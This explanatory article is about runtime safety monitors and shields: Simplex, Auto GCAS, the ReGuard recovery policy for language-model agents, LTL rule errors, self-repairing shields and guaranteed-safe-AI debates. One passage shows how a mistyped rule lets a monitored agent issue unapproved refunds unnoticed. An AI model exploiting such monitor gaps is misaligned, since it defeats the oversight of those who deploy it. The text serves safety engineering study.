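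### Why Simplex needs a verified backup

For machines that can't simply stop, the Simplex architecture hands control to a backup controller. Its guarantee holds only if the monitor switches while the machine is still in the backup's recoverable region, the states from which the backup can keep it safe, so engineers have to verify both the backup and the switching rule.

If engineers only assume that the backup works, they lose the guarantee. Suppose a car approaching a wall has worn brakes that supply half the force the engineers assumed. Two meters from the wall, the monitor still allows a speed of 2 meters per second, and it switches to the backup as designed. But the car now needs 4 meters to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.4 meters per second.

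Verifying a backup controller can be hard. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that engineers can calculate a backup and a switching rule directly if linear equations describe the machine and its limits. No direct method exists for other machines. Neural networks and programs that solve a new optimization problem at every step often control such machines well, but both are difficult to verify in advance.

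### Checking the backup's plan while the machine runs

Mehmood and colleagues' alternative, Black-Box Simplex, doesn't require a verified backup. It checks each of the backup's plans just before the machine might need it:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The backup produces a plan that starts with this command and then brings the machine to a condition it can hold indefinitely.
3. A decision module simulates the plan. If the machine's behavior is uncertain, the module calculates every state that the machine could reach.
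4. If the plan is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If not, the module carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

For example, a car starts 4 meters from the wall at 1 meter per second. Its primary controller always wants to accelerate, and its backup always plans to brake after that. The module checks once a second:

| Time | Distance | Speed | Result of accelerating for 1 second, then braking | Command carried out |
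|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 m | 1 m/s | stops 0.5 m from the wall | accelerate |
| 1 s | 2.5 m | 2 m/s | hits the wall | brake, from the stored plan |
| 2 s | 1 m | 1 m/s | hits the wall | brake, from the stored plan |
| 3 s | 0.5 m | 0 | hits the wall | stay still |

A faulty backup can't cause a crash here. If a bug left the braking out of the backup's plan, the simulation would end in a collision and the module would reject the plan. If a check takes too long, the module abandons it and uses the stored plan.

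Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the primary controller and backup propose, if it starts with a safe plan and the module never accepts an unsafe one. The module could meet this condition by rejecting every new plan, so they also prove that the primary controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe way out, the backup always finds one, and the module accepts every safe plan.

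In one case study of Black-Box Simplex, 15 simulated F-16s had to cross a circle to the opposite side. When neural networks flew the aircraft without checks, two of them collided. With Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and flew in a pattern roughly like a roundabout.

The runtime check replaces the proof that the backup is safe, but it still relies on a model of the machine. If the model didn't account for the worn brakes, the module would approve plans that crash the machine into the wall. Each plan also needs a safe place to end. For a group of airplanes, Mehmood and colleagues suggest ending in circles that don't cross, which the aircraft can keep flying until people intervene.

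The method might also work for the bank's agent. Before subtracting the $200, the agent could plan how to undo the change, and the monitor could check that its rules would permit every step.

### How Auto GCAS takes over

Auto GCAS, the system that rescued the F-16 student pilot, has only one backup maneuver, the roll and pull-up. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the system predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares that path with an onboard terrain map. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't respond, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

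The designers chose a fixed escape maneuver rather than having a program calculate the best one for each emergency. Engineers could verify the fixed maneuver in advance, and an onboard computer could predict it quickly. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots viewed the system much more favorably because they recognized the maneuver from their training. In tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure.

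In the May 2016 rescue, the pilot was unconscious and could not respond to warnings. One sounded in the cockpit just before the diving aircraft passed 11,000 feet, and another, at around 8,000 feet, told him to pull up. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed "two recover" three times. According to Airman Magazine, the pilot was less than four seconds from death when the system took over. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* adds that he regained consciousness during the maneuver and pulled up harder himself.

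The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the laboratory and NASA, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of its Israeli division gave the same figures when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The laboratory's page is undated, so its count may be older. Both counts exceed an earlier Air Force forecast that the system would save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life.

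### Why preventing collisions ranks third

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that this order may seem backward for a collision avoidance system.

A missed rescue leaves the pilot no worse off than without the system, but an unnecessary recovery can create a new danger, as happened on Qantas Flight 72. An F-16 that suddenly pulled up while refueling in the air could hit the tanker. A failure in the navigation equipment could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The "do no harm" requirements therefore forbid a recovery during refueling or after a failure in any equipment the system depends on. They also require that the pilot be able to interrupt the maneuver.

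"Do not interfere" means that pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation. Intervening earlier would prevent more collisions, but it would also interrupt pilots who were about to pull up themselves. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. It would then prevent no collisions, so ranking collision prevention low may have saved lives.

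To find out how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly toward the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They measured how much longer the pilots could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They concluded that an automatic recovery wouldn't bother pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left, which gives the system about a second and a half in which to start one.

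This order of priorities wouldn't suit every machine. Hobbs and colleagues note that a false alarm from an elevator door does little harm because people can take the stairs, while failing to detect a person in the doorway could injure them.

The first two requirements also leave gaps in the F-16's protection. Auto GCAS doesn't act during landings, at speeds too low for the maneuver, or when the aircraft's angle of attack is already excessive. Pilots can turn it off or select a low-flying mode with smaller safety buffers. An error in the terrain map could cause a missed recovery or an unnecessary one. The system also doesn't prevent collisions with other aircraft. Engineers developed a separate system for those, then combined the two so that a maneuver to avoid one danger takes the other into account.

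The Air Force Research Laboratory says that, within these limits, Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes cause three quarters of all F-16 deaths.

### Late interventions and rapid switching

A fallback takes time to work. In the 2016 dive, the F-16 lost more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds, so it would have fallen over 450 feet further for each half-second of delay.

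The car shows how a monitor has to allow for this. Suppose τ seconds pass between the monitor's decision and the moment the brakes take effect, and the car keeps its speed v in the meantime. It travels vτ meters before it starts to slow down and v²/2 meters afterward. To stop within d meters, it needs

vτ + v²/2 ≤ d, which is the same as v ≤ √(τ² + 2d) − τ.

Two meters from the wall, this gives the following limits:

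| Delay before braking | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m/s |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.56 m/s |
| 1 second | 1.24 m/s |
| 5 seconds | 0.39 m/s |

The last row could represent a person who has to notice an alarm, work out what is wrong and take the controls. With a backup that slow, the car would have to approach the wall at less than a fifth of its original speed limit. Alternatively, the monitor could raise the alarm sooner. If the car were traveling at 2 meters per second, the monitor would need to alert the person 12 meters from the wall, whereas automatic braking could start 2 meters from it.

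A different problem arises when the monitor returns control to the primary controller. Suppose the backup brakes whenever the car reaches its speed limit, and the primary controller takes over again as soon as the car is below it. The primary controller then accelerates to the limit and the backup brakes again, perhaps many times a second. This is the flickering mentioned earlier, which control engineers call chatter. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out moving parts, interrupt other equipment and make the ride unpleasant.

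One remedy for chatter is to use two thresholds. The backup could take over at the speed limit and return control only when the car has slowed to 80% of it. Another is to blend the two controllers' commands near the limit, so that braking increases gradually. A third is latching, in which the backup stays in charge until the machine meets a set condition. Auto GCAS latches until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground, while other systems stay latched until a person examines the problem and resets them. Keeping the backup in control longer reduces chatter, but it also interrupts the machine's task for longer. After a false alarm, a latch prolongs an intervention that wasn't needed.

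### A learned recovery policy for language-model agents

Most safety filters for language models only refuse. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that refusing isn't enough when a model acts in the world, because an agent that refuses to steer a car toward safety can cause a crash. Their system, ReGuard, replaces a dangerous action with one meant to lead back to safety.

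The method starts with a margin, a number that measures the distance from failure. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or the edge of the road. Each situation then has a value:

V = the largest, over all ways of acting, of the smallest margin that ever occurs.

For example, if the car's best maneuver clears an obstacle by half a meter, V is 0.5. If every maneuver ends in a crash, V is negative. A situation is viable when V is zero or more.

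Nobody can calculate V exactly for most tasks, so Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model with 1 billion parameters to estimate it. They trained it in a simulator, which simulated the consequences of its actions. ReGuard uses the estimates to judge an agent's proposed action and to find a replacement. It works with different agents and doesn't need access to their internals.

In the first test, the model received a written description of a car's surroundings and chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. Here each guardrail drove the car by itself:

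| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail given the exact state of the simulation | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's opinion of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard did far better than the general-purpose models, which had no training for the task. Newer models might do better than GPT-5.

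Pandya and colleagues then had ReGuard monitor other language models as they drove, and compared it with a filter that could only stop. The stopping filter had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation before the car crashed, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Cars with the stopping filter reached the goal no more often than unprotected cars, while cars with ReGuard reached it more often than with any other system tested.

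The stopping filter also often detected danger too late for recovery. The researchers paired it with a recovery policy that had reached the goal 81.9% of the time when driving alone, but the combination did barely better than stopping. The filter was trained only to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often triggered when no steering could prevent one. ReGuard's monitor and recovery policy were trained together, so the monitor tended to intervene while that policy could still avoid a crash.

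In a shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. An agent that refused to act would have checked out over budget. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, while the untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems reliably.

In a third test, ReGuard played a passenger advising a driver, which was another language model. Its advice raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that responded only to urgent warnings, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers told ReGuard which way to steer in this test, so the results measure how well it persuaded the driver, not whether it could choose the direction itself.

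A learned recovery policy lacks the guarantee that a verified backup would provide. With an exact V, a monitor could block every action from which no recovery is possible. ReGuard has only an estimate, which overstates the recovery policy's ability. In the driving test, ReGuard flagged only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy would fail to save the car, and approved the rest. The monitor of the car with worn brakes made a similar error when it assumed more stopping power than the car had.

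Even the exact formula that ReGuard approximates is weaker than the water-tank shield's worst-case test, because the formula averages over what might happen next. If an action has a 90% chance of leaving a margin of 1 meter and a 10% chance of a crash that counts as −2, the average is 0.7, so the monitor would allow it.

Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably identifies unsafe outcomes, and that they train it for one fixed safety rule. Engineers could recover some of the lost assurance by using ReGuard as the unverified backup in Black-Box Simplex and checking each of its plans before using it. These checks would require a model of the world accurate enough to support a proof, and a simulator good enough for training may not be that accurate.

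## Whether errors in the rules are easier to find and fix

A mask, shield or monitor moves some errors out of the policy and into a written rule and a model of the world. This is progress only if people can find and fix errors more easily there.

### What a short rule makes easier

The safety rule for the water tank has four lines. Two of them keep the level above 0 and below 100 liters, and the other two limit how often the valve may change. Alshiekh and colleagues write the line about closing the valve as

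G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close).

This formula is in linear temporal logic (LTL), the most common kind of temporal logic. G means "at every step", and each X means "one step later". If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that, three in all.

Suppose an engineer forgets the last term, so that the valve may reopen after two seconds. A colleague who knows the notation can find the mistake by counting the X's. A single test also reveals it, because the faulty rule allows the sequence open, closed, closed, open, which it should forbid. To find the same error in a neural network, someone would have to watch it run the tank until it reopened the valve too early.

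The repair is also quick. A program computed the tank's shield in less than a second. The shield depends only on the rule and the model of the tank, so a corrected one would protect agents trained with either of the two learning algorithms that Alshiekh and colleagues used in their tank tests.

Writing a rule down can also expose mistakes elsewhere. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) says that the head of Anthropic's coding tool had a model restate some of the company's code in a formal language, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a company that verifies software, think the method works because it forces people and models to spell out their assumptions.

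### How often people write the wrong rule

A short rule helps only if people understand it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk on using LTL to plan robots' movements. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither he nor the audience noticed.

The researchers asked people to translate short English sentences into LTL and LTL formulas into English. The table shows how often the answers were wrong:

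| Group | English into LTL | LTL into English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, most of them in formal methods | 28% | 15% |
| 11 later students, who explained their reasoning aloud | 47% | 24% |

Error rates in real projects may be lower. The study used questions that had revealed the most misunderstandings in an earlier round, and the students were supposed to check the grammar of their formulas but not the meaning. Some "wrong" answers were also reasonable readings of ambiguous English. For example, "Blue will turn on" can mean that a blue light is on at some point, or that it changes from off to on.

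The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Without it, an LTL formula applies only to the first moment. In the online store, the rule that refunds need approval could go wrong like this:

| Formula | What the monitor checks |
|---|---|
| G(refund → approved) | every step |
| refund → approved | only the first step |

An agent that first looks up the order satisfies the second formula, whatever it does afterward. It can then issue refunds without approval, even though the monitor enforces its rule correctly.

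Many people also overlook that "x until y" in LTL requires y to happen eventually. About half of the first group of students and nine of the 11 later ones made this mistake. If the store wrote "no refund until approval" with this operator, every conversation that ended without an approval would break the rule, even if nobody had asked for a refund. LTL users can avoid the problem with a weaker version of "until", which Anand and colleagues use for their rule that an agent must check the distance before booking a trip.

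The store would probably discover the "until" mistake within a day, because the monitor would raise alarms about ordinary conversations. The missing "always" raises no alarms, so it could go unnoticed until someone audits the refunds. This is a general weakness of the argument that rules are easy to debug, because often nobody complains when a rule permits too much, as users do when it blocks too much.

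A second reader helps less than the error rates suggest, because the researchers' most common mistake in both writing and reading formulas concerned "always". Writers left it out, and readers tended to assume it was there when it wasn't, so a reviewer could overlook the same error that the writer had made. Multiplying the error rates gives only about a 4% chance (0.28 × 0.15) that a researcher writes a wrong formula and a colleague misreads it, but this assumes that the two errors are independent. Greenman and colleagues suggest that some participants would have avoided their mistakes if they had also been required to give one example that satisfies the formula and one that breaks it.

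### Language models as rule writers

MENTOR, the shield by Anand and colleagues, applies this advice automatically by having one model translate a company's manual into rules and another test the translation on example runs. The researchers used Claude Opus 5 for this, on a subscription that costs $100 a month, and each manual needs translating only once. When they used weaker models to translate and test, the shielded agents complied less often. This shows that poor translations do harm, but not what share of the rules was wrong.

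Agreement between the models is also weak evidence where the manual is ambiguous, because both may misinterpret it in the same way. A better test compares the rules with real behavior. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs and found that their contracts missed a quarter of the unsafe ones. For this kind of test, someone must have judged the runs independently of the rules.

### When a policy depends on its shield

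Fixing the rule instead of the policy can leave the policy worse than it looks. This can happen under both of Alshiekh and colleagues' reward schemes, one of which gives a blocked action the reward of the action that replaces it, while the other punishes it.

Suppose a robot at the top of a stairwell can go forward or turn left, and the shield turns every attempt to go forward into a left turn. Each move costs 1 point of energy. The agent rates an action it has never tried at 0 and chooses the action with the highest rating. Ignoring later moves, training gives these results:

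| Training method | Rating of "forward" | Rating of "left" | What the robot does without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forward" gets the left turn's reward | −1 | −1 | may go either way |
| "Forward" gets a punishment of −10 | −10 | −1 | turns left |
| The shield never offers "forward" | 0 | −1 | goes forward |

The first method teaches the agent that going forward is as good as turning left, which is true only while the shield is on. Punishment teaches it to avoid these stairs, but it may never have tried to go forward at another stairwell. The shield therefore has to stay on after training with either method.

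The last row shows that a shield placed before the agent can have the same problem. The robot prefers the stairs because it has no experience of them.

Punishing an agent for blocked actions can also reduce its performance. In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid while avoiding a moving opponent. The only agent to find the best route gave the shield a ranked list of three actions and was not punished for blocked ones, so it got no warning about which actions were dangerous. Agents that were punished, or that offered only one action at a time, settled on worse routes.

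The dependence is harmless as long as the shield stays on and its rule stays the same. If engineers remove the shield or loosen the rule, the policy may immediately choose actions it has never learned to evaluate. Language models may develop a similar dependence. Lee and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 nano failed under an XML mask because it had trained on masked JSON.

### The same rule in every copy

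An engineer can fix a shared rule once for every system that uses it, but a mistake in the rule also affects all of them. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have their own way of sorting patients' messages, and each makes a serious mistake on one day in a hundred. On a typical day, about ten clinics make a mistake. If all 1,000 instead share a rule that fails on one day in a hundred, they all fail on the same day and none fail on the other 99.

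Both cases average ten failures a day. But a regional hospital that can handle ten late emergencies in a day may not be able to handle a thousand. A thousand failures in one day are also much harder to overlook, so somebody would probably correct the rule quickly.

The comparison also favors the policies too much, because many clinics would probably use the same few language models and so share their mistakes. A shared rule therefore adds less new risk than the example suggests, especially if the alternative is a single model with no rule. Repairs can also spread errors. Airbus's fix for one sensor problem put a different flaw into every A330.

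A proof can also make people stop looking for errors. Testers attacked a compression program that had machine-checked proofs of correctness, using automated tools that included Claude. They found two bugs. One let an attacker disable the program, because nobody had specified that this must be impossible. The other was in supporting software that the proofs assumed was correct. The testers had great difficulty finding errors, so the proofs had clearly helped, but a user who took "verified" to mean "free of bugs" would have been wrong. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people use the word to mean many different things. He is optimistic about the method but doesn't automatically trust a system because someone has verified it.

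### Repairing a rule during operation

When the environment model turns out to be wrong, engineers usually have to stop the system and rebuild its shield. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shield that does this automatically. They write rules in a restricted form of LTL called GR(1), in which every specification has the structure

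assumptions about the environment → guarantees by the system.

Each side can include starting conditions, rules for every step, and goals that must be met again and again. This restriction makes shields much faster to compute than they are for LTL in general.

Their main example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. One guarantee requires the pump to run after the water gets high. Another requires it to be off after methane appears, because the pump could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the pump would have to be both on and off, so the shield has no permitted action.

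The repair works as follows:

1. A checker compares each observation with the assumptions. When high water and methane appear together, it pauses the agent.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples loosens the assumptions until they allow what just happened. Here it can simply delete the assumption that the two never coincide.
3. A second program tests whether any shield could still keep every guarantee. If not, it shows how the environment could force a violation.
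4. The learning program uses this information to loosen the guarantees, trying smaller changes before larger ones. The pump now has to run at high water only when there is no methane.
5. The second program computes a new shield, and the agent continues.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired assumptions allow the surprising event and everything the old assumptions allowed. They also prove that the system can meet the repaired guarantees whenever the repaired assumptions hold. But those guarantees are weaker than the original ones, so a mine that floods while methane is present now complies with the rules.

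The logic doesn't determine which guarantee to give up. Letting the pump run in methane would also have restored consistency, but the paper weakens the flooding rule instead, on the assumption that pumping in methane is more dangerous. Someone has to make that judgment, and if they make it badly, the repaired shield will enforce the wrong priority. If every stricter repair failed, the procedure could end with a guarantee that permits everything.

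The same method could work for the water tank after the plumber fits a wider pipe. The repair would allow for the higher inflow, which would reveal a conflict between the rule against overflowing and the three-second rule for the valve. Dropping the three-second rule would wear the valve slightly but prevent the tank from overflowing.

Repair can't begin until the checker detects something that the assumptions exclude. Open taps could delay this by hiding the tank's extra inflow, for example. Some assumptions can never trigger a repair because no finite record can disprove them. A version of the mine example where high water must eventually clear requires assuming that methane will at some point disappear for two steps in a row. If it doesn't, the checker can only warn that the wait has been long.

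The researchers trained agents in a simulated mine where the original assumption held, then tested them in one where it didn't. Rewards are negative because pumping and high water cost points:

| System | Rules kept in training | Rules kept in the test | Reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
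| Learning agent with a self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

The self-repairing shield complied with the repaired rules 100% of the time and lost little reward. No system could have kept the original rules when high water and methane occurred together. The 100% compliance shows that the repair worked as designed, but it doesn't show that the mine stayed dry.

A second test used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield was designed on the assumption that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the test it fell by two once the supply was down to 48 of 64 units. The repair kept the rule against running out and dropped the goals of reaching divers in two depth zones. The self-repairing shield prevented the submarine from running out of oxygen in every trial, while a static shield built from the original assumptions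 always failed.

This was possible because the submarine still had 48 units of oxygen when the change came. It can dive to a depth of 92 and rises 4 per step, so surfacing from the bottom takes 23 steps, which use 46 units at the faster rate. The original shield would have let the submarine stay at the bottom with only 30 units left, because the ascent used 23 at the old rate. If the change had come then, no repair could have saved it.

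An agent may also perform worse with a repaired shield than with one it trained with. In Seaquest, agents that had the repaired rules from the start scored 76 points on average, compared with 59 for those whose shield changed during the test. This difference could be due to chance, because each group had only five training runs and results varied widely between runs. Georgescu and colleagues also note that their method needs a world with a limited number of states, and that repairs could become slow for large specifications.

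### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Even a correct rule fails if the program that enforces it has a bug. Until recently, proving such programs correct was too expensive for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

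OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a project that started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any make it fail. The researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements, which Claude proved for every input up to 64 megabytes. The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, a language in which a computer checks each step. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in the XML-reading library libexpat, and prepared fixes for them.

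EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library, and show that the program finishes normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply within a model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system, which is their own environment model.

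In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that language models would be good at writing proofs because their nonsense does no harm. The proof checker rejects every invalid proof, and the model has to try again. No comparable checker exists for the rules. If a rule is wrong, the checker will still accept a valid proof that the program obeys it.

Output masks, shields and the programs that read their output are ordinary software, so this kind of work could make their code much more reliable. But the project could start from properties that were already clear, such as that a program should not crash. Claude also proved that compression code in the Linux kernel follows its specification, which was a published technical standard. A store's refund policy is rarely so precise. If engineers forgot the condition r > 0, they could still prove that the refund monitor never crashes, but it would accept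 a refund of −100.

Tolmach and Klaus conclude that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Their employer sells help with those tasks, but the library proofs support their conclusion.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed building very capable AI systems around the same kind of guarantee. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They argued that testing alone can't provide enough assurance where a failure could be catastrophic.

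The water-tank shield is a tiny example of this framework, with two flows of water in its world model and four lines in its specification. Critics doubt that world models and specifications can scale to larger problems. To prove that an AI system won't help anyone start an epidemic, engineers would need a model of biology and human behavior, measurements of the present state of both, and a formal definition of harm. A proof based on a poor model could be worse than no proof if people trusted it.

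Supporters reply that the guarantee was meant to be relative to a model, and that the model need not describe everything. It can cover one narrow task and allow for a wide range of possible events. The F-16's collision avoidance system saves pilots with a narrow model, little more than a terrain map and a prediction of one maneuver. But if a model allows for too wide a range of events, there may be no possible shield, as happened when the tank's model allowed an inflow of 33 liters a second.

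Recent progress has mostly improved the verifier. In 2024, critics could object that proofs about real software took experts years, but that objection is now much weaker. The objections to the world model and the specification remain, although language models can help draft both. MENTOR does this for company manuals, and its developers expect such translations to improve as language models do.

The approach therefore looks most promising where mistakes are survivable and leave a record. A store can test its refund rule on last year's refunds and correct the rule when an auditor finds a bad refund. Engineers who want to rule out a catastrophe have no past cases to test their rule on and may not get a chance to correct it.
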